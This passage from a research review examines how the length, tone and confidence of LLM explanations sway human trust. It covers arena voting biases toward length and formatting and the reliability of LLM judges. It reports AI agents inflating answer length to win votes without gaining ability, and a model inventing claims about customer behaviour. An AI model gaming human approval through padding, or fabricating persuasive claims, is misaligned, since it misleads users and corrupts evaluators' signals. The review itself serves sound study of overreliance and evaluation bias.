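The experiment can show whether tone moved people's predictions, but it also leaves open whether tone led them to accept bad advice, because nobody checked whether the advice was right. GPT-4o put 100 defendants in a low, medium or high risk category, and its choice matched the dataset's for 54 of them. Okoso and colleagues drew their 30 cases from those 54. The dataset's categories come from COMPAS, another program that predicts reoffending, and not from records of who reoffended, so participants saw only advice on which two programs agreed.

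### Longer explanations and greater confidence

Researchers can tell whether an explanation misleads people only if they know whether the answer is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) therefore used exam and trivia questions in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Each of their 301 participants read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

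In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models gave by default. In the second, 179 people read explanations that varied in two ways. Each one expressed low, medium or high confidence, with a phrase such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". It was also either long, short or reduced to a bare statement of confidence with no reasons. Three models wrote the texts:

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
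|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | Multiple choice | Multiple choice | Trivia |
| Words in a long explanation (median) | 115 | 64 | 95 |
| Words in a short explanation (median) | 34 | 24 | 24 |

The bare statements had a median length of nine words. The paper usually calls the third model GPT-4o, but it specifies the smaller GPT-4o mini.

People rated answers with long explanations as more likely to be correct than answers with short ones, and rated answers with only a bare statement as the least likely. Steyvers and colleagues found strong evidence for both differences. The Bayes factor was 25 for long versus short explanations, which means that the data are 25 times as likely if a difference exists as if it doesn't, and over 100 for short explanations versus bare statements.

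Readers of the long explanations were more confident than readers of bare statements, but no better at telling right answers from wrong. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability with the AUC, which is the probability that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. It was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the Bayes factor moderately favoured no difference.

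Both figures are low partly because of the design. The phrases about confidence were unrelated to the model's confidence, so a reader who believed them would often have been misled. With the default explanations in the first experiment, the AUC was about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence, taken from the probabilities they assigned to their answers. These probabilities therefore contained information about likely mistakes that was missing from the explanations.

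This experiment does not separate length from level of detail, because the longer texts usually gave more reasons. Someone who does not know the subject may sensibly take reasons as a sign of competence. That did not help here, because the same questions appeared with explanations of every length, so long explanations accompanied right answers no more often than short ones.

The instruction about confidence also changed the reasons GPT-3.5 gave. One question asked what two carts share immediately after they collide and stick together, and the model correctly chose their velocity. When it was told to write a long explanation that sounded unsure, its explanation included the objection that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. A reader who became less confident in the answer may have been responding to that false objection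 as well as to the cautious wording.

The three models are old, and newer ones would answer far more of these questions correctly. But the effect of length comes from how readers judge answers, so better answers would not necessarily remove it. It would mislead fewer readers, because more of the answers they trusted would be correct.

### Better judgement without better answers

Steyvers and colleagues also examined the effect of matching the phrases to the models' real confidence by keeping only the cases in which the two happened to agree, such as "I am not sure" alongside an answer the model had assigned a low probability. In these cases, people were clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones than readers of the default explanations were.

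Despite this improvement, participants' own answers were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose their own answer after seeing the model's. They chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

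Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell a reader which other answer is right, and participants in this study had to choose using only what they already knew. Outside the experiment, a reader who doubted an answer could look it up or ask somebody, so more accurate confidence might improve decisions there.

### When satisfied readers miss more errors

Overreliance, or accepting wrong outputs, can increase while other results improve. Suppose that staff at a bank review the decisions of its fraud filter. The bank tries two versions of the explanations, with these invented results:

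| | Plain version | Polished version |
|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Right decisions that staff accept | 75% | 90% |
| Wrong decisions that staff catch | 60% | 35% |

Staff like the polished version better, but they miss 65% of the filter's errors with it, compared with 40% with the plain version. How often they make the right call overall depends on *p*, the share of the filter's decisions that are right:

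share of correct calls = *p* × (right decisions accepted) + (1 − *p*) × (wrong decisions caught)

If the filter is right 80% of the time, staff make the correct call in 79% of cases with the polished explanation and 72% with the plain one. If the filter is right only half the time, staff do worse with the polished explanation, making the correct call in 62.5% of cases compared with 67.5% with the plain one. They do equally well with either explanation when the filter is right 62.5% of the time.

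A bank that wants its staff to catch the filter's mistakes should choose the plain version in either case. It could not learn this from satisfaction scores or, if the filter is fairly accurate, from the overall share of correct decisions. Researchers therefore have to report results for right and wrong outputs separately.

### Explanations for right and wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people to each answer eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from Theta, an invented assistant whose responses GPT-4o had written in advance. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half came with an explanation of up to 180 words, and half came with three links to sources, in every combination. The experiment compares answers with and without an explanation, so it doesn't show whether the length of an explanation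 matters.

| Theta's response | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong | Rating of the justification when it was wrong (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.81 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.51 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 3.90 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.44 |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. When it was wrong, explanations lowered people's accuracy from 21.8% to 17.2%. People also rated the wrong answer as much better justified when it was explained, and this rating was almost the same as for an explained right answer (5.52). Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without any support, 65% of people wrote one, compared with 28% when it gave an explanation.

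The increase in overreliance is less certain than the increase in agreement with right answers. The regression results imply a p-value of roughly .09 for wrong answers alone and .002 for right ones. The explanations raised people's accuracy by 11 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when Theta was wrong. By the formula above, they would improve people's overall accuracy as long as Theta was right more than about 30% of the time.

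The level of agreement with wrong answers is probably unusual too, because Kim and colleagues picked questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right. For these questions, the wrong answer often seems more natural, which explains why people agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones. Some of the 78.2% would have given the wrong answer even without Theta.

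Adding source links to a wrong answer raised the rating of its justification from 2.81 to 3.90 but lowered agreement with the answer from 78.2% to 68.2%. Adding an explanation raised both the rating and agreement. A designer therefore can't tell from a higher rating alone whether overreliance has risen or fallen.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When an answer was wrong, participants who opened its links were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. However, participants chose whether to open links, so some of this difference may be because more careful people opened them.

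Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not. Their ratings of the justification differed by only 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. The contradictions arose by chance and affected only three questions, so other features of those questions may have contributed to these differences.

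### Reasoning that readers find helpful

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compares several kinds of explanation. The participants had finished high school and judged answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. There were about 25 people in each of five groups:

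| What people saw with the answer | Found it helpful | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | not asked | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Full reasoning trace | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% |

A reasoning trace is the text that a model such as DeepSeek R1 produces before it answers. To judge helpfulness, people said whether the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer.

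The one-sided argument was the most popular explanation, and people who saw it accepted the most wrong answers. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference between two groups has a standard error of at least 7 points. The 3.8-point increase over seeing no explanation could easily be due to chance. Even the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided arguments might be, and the main text reports no significance tests.

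The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

The group that saw only the answer did worst on this measure, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for the group that saw a one-sided argument. This contradicts the paper's claim that explanations increased false trust. The figure was lower with the argument because people accepted many more right answers, although they also accepted a few more wrong ones. An explanation can therefore reduce false trust while increasing overreliance.

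The paper's figures don't support its further conclusion that reasoning traces are persuasive without being informative. Compared with people who saw only the answer, people who read the traces accepted right answers 15 percentage points more often and wrong answers about as often.

Stronger evidence that convincing explanations hide errors comes from comparing responses within each group. The published percentages are detailed enough to work out how many wrong answers people accepted when they did and didn't find the explanation helpful:

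| | Wrong answers accepted when helpful | Wrong answers accepted when not helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Argument for the answer | 49 of 82 (60%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |
| Arguments for and against | 30 of 66 (45%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Full reasoning trace | 43 of 51 (84%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |
| Summary of the trace | 44 of 62 (71%) | 7 of 38 (18%) |

Readers who found a trace helpful caught 8 of 51 errors, while those who didn't caught 38 of 49. This doesn't prove that seeming helpful made the traces misleading, because people rated the explanation after they had judged the answer, and someone who has just decided an answer is wrong is unlikely to praise the reasoning behind it. The pattern was also much weaker for the one-sided arguments and absent for the two-sided ones.

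The two-sided arguments are the most promising of these explanations, since people who saw them accepted wrong answers least often and still liked the arguments. They differ from the others in content, because they add objections to the answer. Presentation may also help people catch errors, as the interactive formats for school mathematics seemed to.

### Ratings that rose while choices stayed the same

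People's decisions can also fail to follow their ratings when no answer is right or wrong. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) asked 529 people to choose an instant coffee or a hotel from four options. All four matched their stated preferences, but only two had a sustainability feature, such as recyclable packaging or an environmental certificate.

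Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained each option in two sentences. In the baseline group, the explanations covered only the person's preferences. In the other three, the explanations of the sustainable options also did one of the following:

- named the feature plainly
- described its benefit, for example that a certified hotel helps preserve the planet
- cited other customers, for example that many guests had chosen the hotel for its certificate

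| Explanation | Average words | Chose a sustainable option | How far it helped them choose, compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 34.1 | 51% | – |
| Feature named | 29 | 54% | +0.47 |
| Benefit described | 37.2 | 69% | +0.50 |
| Other customers cited | 36.7 | 67% | +0.40 |

All three kinds of sustainability text raised the ratings by about the same amount on a seven-point scale, but only two clearly changed what people chose. Describing the benefit more than doubled the odds of a sustainable choice compared with naming the feature (odds ratio 2.21, p = .003), and citing other customers raised the odds by 75% (p = .032).

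Ratings of how difficult the decision was followed the choices more closely. Compared with the baseline, people rated the decision 0.84 points less difficult when the text described a benefit and 0.40 points less difficult when it cited other customers, but not significantly less difficult when it just named the feature. Ratings of the decision may therefore predict behaviour better than ratings of the text, although one study with four groups can't establish this.

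The choices were hypothetical, and the sustainable options also carried a visual badge in all three groups. Halimeh and colleagues added the badge after a pilot study in which text alone had much weaker effects. The badge can't explain the differences among the three groups, but the same wording might have a weaker effect without it.

The texts also contained different claims. Halimeh and colleagues used another model to check whether each statement about sustainability matched the option's verified feature, and 99.2% did. But they also asked Claude to say what similar customers "actually did" and gave it only the option's features and the reader's preferences, so it apparently invented the customers' behaviour. The check could not catch this because it covered only the sustainability feature. Some of the increase in sustainable choices may therefore come from a false claim about popularity.

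### Whether to adjust for length

The texts that changed people's choices were also about eight words longer than the plain ones. Halimeh and colleagues argue against adjusting for length in their main analysis. They reason that describing a benefit takes more words than naming a feature, so length is part of the treatment and adjusting for it would remove part of what they wanted to measure.

This is right for a company choosing between two prompts, because its customers will read the whole text and it wants to know the total effect. It is less convincing as a defence of the paper's broader conclusion that choices depended on how the sustainability information was presented, not merely on its presence. If any eight extra words would have had the same effect, the benefit and the other customers would not explain it. The findings on length and confidence make this worth checking, even though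 they involved differences much larger than eight words.

Adjusting statistically for length would not settle the matter, because length was not assigned at random. Within each group, texts may have been longer because the reader had stated more preferences or because the certificate had a longer name. The adjustment would then mix the effect of extra words with the effects of those differences.

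Halimeh and colleagues separately tested whether people in the three groups that got sustainability information were more likely to choose the sustainable options when the explanations for those options were longer relative to the other two. The odds ratio was 1.24, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 1.84. They conclude that even an odds ratio of 1.84 would be too small to explain their results.

The check makes length an unlikely explanation for the whole effect of describing a benefit, but it doesn't rule out length as an explanation for the effect of citing other customers. The claim that presentation matters rests on comparing these two texts with one that names the feature plainly, which gives odds ratios of 2.21 for describing a benefit and 1.75 for citing other customers. The top of the interval for the length effect is 1.84, which is larger than the second ratio. It is below both ratios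 only when the texts are compared with the baseline (2.39 and 1.89).

The difference in length may also have affected how the options looked side by side on the screen. The other two options had explanations that covered only preferences and averaged about 34 words in the baseline group. If these explanations were equally long in the other groups, a plainly described sustainable option had a shorter explanation than the other two, while one with a stated benefit had a longer explanation. Naming the feature might have worked better if its text had not been the shortest on the screen.

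A better experiment would match the lengths before anyone reads the texts. Each explanation has one sentence about the reader's preferences and one about sustainability. The experimenters could make a longer copy of both the plain and benefit versions by adding about eight words, but no new reason, to the first sentence and leaving the second unchanged. Comparing the plain and benefit versions at equal length would show the effect of describing the benefit, and comparing the two lengths of each version would show the effect of the extra words.

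## Votes on chatbot answers

Public arenas, where people vote on chatbot answers, can't make the answers the same length the way an experimenter could. But they collect far more judgements, usually on questions the voters wrote themselves.

The best-known arena is Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 at the research organisation LMSYS. A company now runs it as Arena (formerly LMArena). A user types a question, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the user votes for the better answer. Users can also choose which two models to compare, but Arena leaves those votes out of its public ranking.

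Only some of the answers people vote on are explanations. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that 26% of prompts in mid-2025 involved coding, 12% creative writing and 7% mathematics, but it has no category for explanations. Two smaller arenas do count them, with one putting them at 15% of the questions it could sort and the other at about a third. Many of these requests are for general explanations, such as how a vaccine works, rather than for the reasons behind a system's output. A vote also records only an overall choice, so it doesn't show whether the winner seemed clearer, more trustworthy or just more pleasant to read.

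### From votes to a ranking

Arenas turn votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every chatbot a strength β. If P is the probability that model A beats model B, then

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β_A − β_B

The left side is the log-odds that A wins, which is zero when both models are equally likely to win. The arena finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to ratings. On the usual scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

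In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features of the answers to this model: length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The log-odds became

(β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each *z* is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ is the style coefficient for that feature. The strengths and style coefficients are estimated together. A model that wins mainly with long answers then gets a lower strength, because the length term accounts for some of its wins.

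Chen, Chiang and colleagues estimated a length coefficient of 0.2381 for the same arena in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025). If two equally strong models give answers that differ only in length, and model A's answer is one unit longer, the log-odds of A winning are 0.2381. The odds are e^0.2381 ≈ 1.27, so A's chance of winning is 1.27 / 2.27, or about 56%.

The unit here is not a word or a hundred words. LMSYS starts from the relative difference in length:

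(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Lengths are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A gap of 20 tokens is a relative difference of 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens. LMSYS then "normalizes" this figure. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which follows the same method, explains that it standardises the figure over all the comparisons, so one unit is one standard deviation.

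LMSYS doesn't report the standard deviation. If, for illustration, it were 0.3, one unit would be the difference between 650 and 350 tokens, and the 56% would apply to an answer nearly twice as long as the other. The unit also depends on which answers people compared, so coefficients from different arenas are only roughly comparable.

The 2024 coefficients show how much the features overlap:

| Feature | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
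|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.267 | – | 0.249 |
| Lists | – | 0.111 | 0.031 |
| Headers | – | 0.044 | 0.024 |
| Bold | – | 0.056 | 0.019 |

The coefficient for lists falls by almost three quarters once the statistical model includes length, because answers with lists also tend to be longer. Adjusting for all four features moved GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th place and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

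Arena has since made the adjusted ranking its default, and it uses the same technique to adjust for other influences on votes. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of ordinary chats into comparisons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these votes favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one that gave the earlier answers in the chat. Arena now adjusts the ranking for both.

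### Friendly answers and emoji

The 2025 analysis added tone and emoji to the model. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the tone of each chatbot's answers, from "very negative" (angry or sarcastic) to "very positive" (excited and highly encouraging). The table shows how often answers in each tone beat neutral ones, and the tone's coefficient when the model also includes length, formatting and emoji:

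| Tone | Wins against neutral | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 64% | 0.029 |
| Positive | 59% | 0.015 |
| Neutral | – | −0.026 |
| Negative | 36% | −0.043 |
| Very negative | 54% | −0.003 |

The number of emoji had a coefficient of −0.004, which is practically zero.

Chen and colleagues conclude that people generally prefer emotional expressiveness to a neutral tone. The raw win rates support this, but cheerful answers may have won partly because they were longer or came from better models. The tone coefficients adjust for both, and the largest is less than a fifth of the coefficient for length, though they are reported without margins of error. The coefficient for very positive answers rises to 0.042 when length and formatting are left out, so some of the apparent appeal of enthusiasm overlaps with the appeal of those features.

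The result for very negative answers probably comes from requests such as "Roast me", where the user wanted an insult. This is a good reason not to apply the averages to explanations. Arena users also ask for jokes and stories, which a neutral tone can easily spoil, whereas the travellers who read route advice were about as satisfied with neutral wording as with any other. There was also no manipulation check, so readers may not have perceived the tones that Gemini assigned.

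### What survives in the French votes

The most thorough analysis of style in an arena uses Compar:IA, which the French government runs. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, examined 137,293 French-language votes that picked a winner, and ranked 116 models. People can continue a conversation before or after voting, so the researchers measured only the text visible when the person voted.

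Each association is expressed as the change in the odds of winning when an answer is one standard deviation higher on a feature than its rival. An 11% increase turns even odds into a 52.6% chance of winning. These figures can't be compared with the coefficients from Chatbot Arena because they are based on the standardised plain difference between the answers, not the relative one.

| Feature | On its own | With other formatting | With length and language too |
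|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | – | – | +16.8% |

The last column uses about 127,000 votes, because some answers lacked a language measure. Variety of vocabulary is the share of distinct words in each 50-word stretch, averaged over the answer. It is almost uncorrelated with length. Three alternative versions of the measure gave increases of 12% to 13%, so the association doesn't depend on one definition, though technical terms may account for some of it. Measures of reading difficulty added little.

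Zilinskas and colleagues identify bold text and varied vocabulary as the two most stable associations, but voters may care just as much about length. The joint model also includes a cruder measure of vocabulary, the share of different words in the whole answer, which falls automatically as a text gets longer. Its coefficient is −26.3%, so it probably absorbs part of the association with length. When the researchers added length to the formatting features alone, length had the largest coefficient, which shrank only after they added the language measures.

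Length was also much more strongly associated with winning among short answers (+44.6%) than among long ones (+6.3%). This roughly fits Grice's maxim of quantity. But people get short and long answers to different kinds of questions, so the pattern may have other causes.

The researchers used keyword rules to identify 44,870 comparisons in which the user had asked for an explanation. In these comparisons, bold text was associated with 26.7% higher odds of winning, lists with 14.4% and headers with 7.3%, while emoji made no clear difference. The figure for lists is about twice the one for all votes, which may mean that people especially like lists in explanations or may reflect length, which these estimates don't adjust for. In the full data, the association with lists disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length and language. Running the joint model on the explanation requests alone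 would be a fairer test. Nobody has checked the keyword rules against human judgement.

In the joint model, the association with bold text was 15.8% when people voted after one message but only 3.1% when they voted after more than one. The association with vocabulary variety changed little (16.2% and 13.7%). Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that visual cues matter most when voters know little else about a model. They add that people choose whether to continue, perhaps because of the task or the quality of the first answers, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

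### A smaller arena with a different order

The RSI Arena produced what looks like a contradictory result. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same starting model, and people at a conference and online compared the results without knowing which was which. The agents then received the votes on their own chatbots and had three days to improve them before a second round of voting. These are the style coefficients from both rounds, with 95% intervals:

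| Feature | First round (795 votes) | Second round (1,096 votes) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.37) | 0.39 (0.24 to 0.56) |
| List items | 0.29 (0.12 to 0.49) | 0.22 (0.07 to 0.37) |
| Bold | 0.22 (0.03 to 0.45) | −0.01 (−0.16 to 0.16) |
| Headers | −0.01 (−0.19 to 0.17) | 0.12 (−0.02 to 0.25) |

In the first round, lists and bold text had larger coefficients than length, but the gap between lists and length was only about 0.12. The intervals imply a standard error of around 0.14 for that gap, or more if the two estimates tend to err in opposite directions. In the second round the order reversed, with length well ahead and bold text at zero. Even the rise in the length coefficient between rounds could be due to chance (p ≈ .09).

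The average across the two rounds, with more weight on the more precise estimates, is about 0.31 for length, 0.25 for lists and 0.08 for bold. This average is rough because the rounds involved different answers, but it suggests that both length and lists were associated with winning and that the votes don't show which mattered more. The RSI Arena has under 2,000 votes, so it is not strong evidence against the larger arenas.

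Before any adjustment, the longer answer won 72% of the first-round votes that picked a winner. The share rose from 57% when the answers were almost equally long to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. Some of the very short answers were probably just bad. The lowest-rated chatbot gave answers of under 150 characters 21% of the time.

### What people ask for and what they reward

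A single coefficient for length is the same for all voters, but some people want short answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines whether people reward what they say they want. It analyses PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 that contains ratings from 1 to 100 rather than arena votes. The 1,396 participants first said how important seven qualities, such as factuality, creativity and safety, were to them. They then rated up to four answers to each of their opening questions.

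Among answers to the same question, each additional standard deviation of length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher, after adjusting for which model wrote the answer and eleven other features of the text. Lists and headings were associated with a rating 1.9 points higher. The survey had not asked about length or about lists and headings. People also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, so someone who wants facts may unintentionally reward length.

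The relative importance people gave to the seven qualities did not predict how much they rewarded length, but their written comments did. People rewarded length less if their comments after other conversations had asked for shorter answers, and more if they had asked for longer ones. The link also held when Chen and colleagues used only comments from earlier conversations, so people justifying a rating they had just given can't entirely explain it.

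The effect was fairly large for people who often asked for brevity. If the relationship is a straight line, going from no such requests to one in every conversation lowers the reward for length by 6.2 points. Someone who asked for brevity in half of their conversations would therefore still reward length, but by about 2.5 points, compared with 5.6 for someone who never asked.

This result has several limitations. The program that searched the comments found only about a fifth of the requests for brevity that a human coder would have found, and it detected one from just 7% of participants. The typical answer in PRISM had 57 words, so "shorter" may mean something different to people who now get several hundred. Knowing a person's comments raised the accuracy of predicting which answers they would prefer by only 0.13 percentage points, from 65.8%, whereas a better model of the average reader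 raised it by 1.11. We can therefore learn something about general preferences from a request for brevity, but little about which answer a particular person will choose next.

### Why a style coefficient is not a causal effect

None of these analyses shows what would happen if someone made an answer longer and changed nothing else. Suppose that voters care only about completeness, and pick the more complete of two answers 70% of the time. If the more complete answer is also the longer one in 80% of pairs, the longer answer will win

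0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%

of the time, even though nobody cares about length. An analyst who measures length but not completeness will find a positive length coefficient.

Including each model's strength solves part of this problem. When Zilinskas and colleagues left the strengths out, the association with bold text rose from 11.0% to 29.1%, so much of the raw pattern arises because popular models use more bold text. But a model's strength is an average over all its answers, so it can't account for a model writing a longer answer when there is more to say. LMSYS gives the example of reasoning questions, where setting out the steps may make an answer both longer and better.

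Voters also choose their own questions. Both models answer the same question, so it doesn't favour either one, but it can change which style wins votes. Sarcasm helps when the user asked for an insult, for example, as does a block of code when the user asked for a program. The coefficients are averages over the questions people happened to ask, and that mix changes. For instance, the votes that Arena began collecting from ordinary chats involve more coding and harder questions.

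Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that users of another arena preferred longer and more heavily formatted answers, and also answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may take the wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that unmeasured differences could explain the preference. For example, slower models may write better answers. The arena evidence on length is also correlational, so it doesn't show that adding words to an answer would make people prefer it.

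A comparison by Zilinskas and colleagues gives no sign that adjusting a ranking for style brings it closer to independent tests of ability, as it should if style were purely a bias. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, for 38 of their models. The correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after adjusting for length and language too. These differences could be due to chance, so they don't show that adjusting makes the ranking worse. Adjusting for length may remove some real quality along with the bias.

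To test how much formatting or length affects votes, researchers would need to randomly vary it within the same answer and let people vote. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for them two years later. Steyvers and colleagues found experimentally that greater length raised readers' confidence, so some of the association between length and votes in arenas is probably causal, but the votes don't show how much.

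### Tuning a chatbot for votes

A chatbot's maker can exploit these associations, whatever their cause. In April 2025, Meta entered Chatbot Arena with a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to appeal to voters. The arena responded by announcing a change to its rules and saying that Meta should have made the customisation clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). In the sentiment analysis published that month, adjusting for style and tone lowered this version of Llama 4 in the ranking and raised the more neutral Claude 3.7.

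Developers can change a model's style without retraining it. The rules Arena published in April 2026 let them choose a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's question. Developers can also lose votes because of a default style they may not have intended for chat. Scale AI found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text where other models used headings and bold type, and that both scored better once the ranking was adjusted for formatting.

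Developers who train directly on votes may make their chatbots' answers longer, as happened in the RSI Arena. One agent there concluded that length was "the only lever" and changed its chatbot's system prompt and training examples to encourage longer answers. The median answer from the chatbot that had come last in the first round grew from 61 tokens to 508. Its rating rose from 207 points below a reference model to 35 below, even after adjustment for style. At equal style, it would win about 45% of votes against the reference instead of 23%. Its scores on tests of ability hardly changed.

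Ratings could also improve without longer answers. Another chatbot gained 98 points relative to the reference with answers of about the same length as before, and the leading chatbot stayed first after its median answer fell from 519 tokens to 305. Huang and colleagues report that agents also used the votes to find unnecessary refusals, repetition and answers that stopped too early.

Companies can also leave the choice to users, through settings pages and custom instructions. According to the PRISM analysis by Chen and colleagues, people usually describe their preferences in broad terms such as "accurate", "concise" or "creative". Their results suggest that asking users directly about length would be more useful to a designer than asking how much they value factuality. But a person who asks for short answers may still rate longer ones higher, so a chatbot that follows the setting perfectly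 may receive lower ratings.

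## Language models as judges in place of readers

Votes and ratings from people take time and money to collect, so researchers often ask a language model to rate texts instead. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) puts the cost of a good model judge at about a tenth of a cent per comparison, so a designer can compare dozens of styles before showing any to readers.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early finding that strong LLM judges agreed with people's preferences over 80% of the time on general chat tasks. Those preferences were about which of two chatbot answers was better overall, so the finding doesn't show whether a model can predict how clear or trustworthy readers will find an explanation.

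### How researchers get a rating and check it

The judge's prompt contains the text, some background and either a rating scale or a second text for comparison. Researchers can take the judge's single answer or find the probability of each possible answer. Some models output these probabilities directly. With others, researchers estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. A judge that gives a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4 has an average rating of 3.6.

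There are two main ways to compare such ratings with people's. Krippendorff's alpha measures whether the numbers agree, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kendall's τ measures only whether the order agrees:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A judge that rates every text one point higher than readers do has a perfect τ but a poor alpha. It would still be useful for choosing between styles, but not for estimating how satisfied readers will be.

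A language model's ratings can be consistent without being accurate. *Screening LLM Judges* also describes a study in which two small models used as judges gave highly repeatable ratings that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

### Film explanations rated by fourteen models

Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, tested language models as judges of explanations for film recommendations. Their recommender followed paths through a network of facts, for example from a film the user had watched, through its genre, to another film. A language model explained 989 recommendations using 18 prompts, which varied in the information they gave it about the user, the recommender and the purpose of the explanation.

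Fourteen models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok, rated the results from 1 to 5. They rated satisfaction, transparency, persuasiveness, understanding of why the film appeared, scrutability (here, whether the explanation would help identify wrong recommendations) and the quality of the recommendation. With repeated runs, this produced nearly nine million ratings. For comparison, 216 people rated 100 of the explanations, taken from five of the prompts. These are the averages over all six qualities:

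| What the prompt contained | People | Judges | People's rank | Judges' rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay reader, aim of transparency | 3.63 | 3.55 | 1 | 2 |
| Lay reader, viewing history, aim of transparency | 3.57 | 3.54 | 2 | 3 |
| Lay reader, viewing history | 3.50 | 3.47 | 3 | 4 |
| Viewing history | 3.49 | 3.58 | 4 | 1 |
| Recommender's path only | 3.12 | 2.61 | 5 | 5 |

Judges and people put seven of the ten possible pairs of prompts in the same order and three in the opposite order, so τ is 0.4. All of this agreement comes from the prompt in the last row, which both ranked lowest. Among the other four prompts, three pairs are in the same order and three in the opposite order, so τ is zero. The judges did not identify people's favourite among these four, but people may not have had a clear one, because their averages differ by only 0.14 points.

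Grok 4.1 Fast was the individual judge closest to people's ratings, with an alpha of 0.45 and a τ of 0.41. Larger models generally came closer than smaller ones. People barely agreed with one another (alpha between 0.04 and 0.11), so no judge could have predicted each reader's rating. The judges' ratings also varied less than people's, so a panel of models would understate how divided readers are.

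### Where the judges failed

The judges did worst on scrutability, the quality people rated highest. People gave it an average of 3.78, while the judges' average was below 3. People who liked an explanation in other ways tended to think it would also reveal bad recommendations, but the judges rated this separately. They may have taken the question more literally, since a fluent account of why a film suits someone needn't help them spot a bad suggestion, but their ratings were still a poor guide to readers' answers.

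Neither people nor model judges reliably penalised invented reasons. The prompt that people liked best contained nothing about the user's tastes or the recommender's path, so the model had to make up the connection. People and judges both ranked the version that reported the real path last. That version was by far the shortest, at about 28 words. Longer explanations got higher ratings from people (correlation 0.46) and judges (0.51), so the low rating may reflect brevity more than any dislike of the facts. Raters also had no record of the path, so they could not check the reasons against it.

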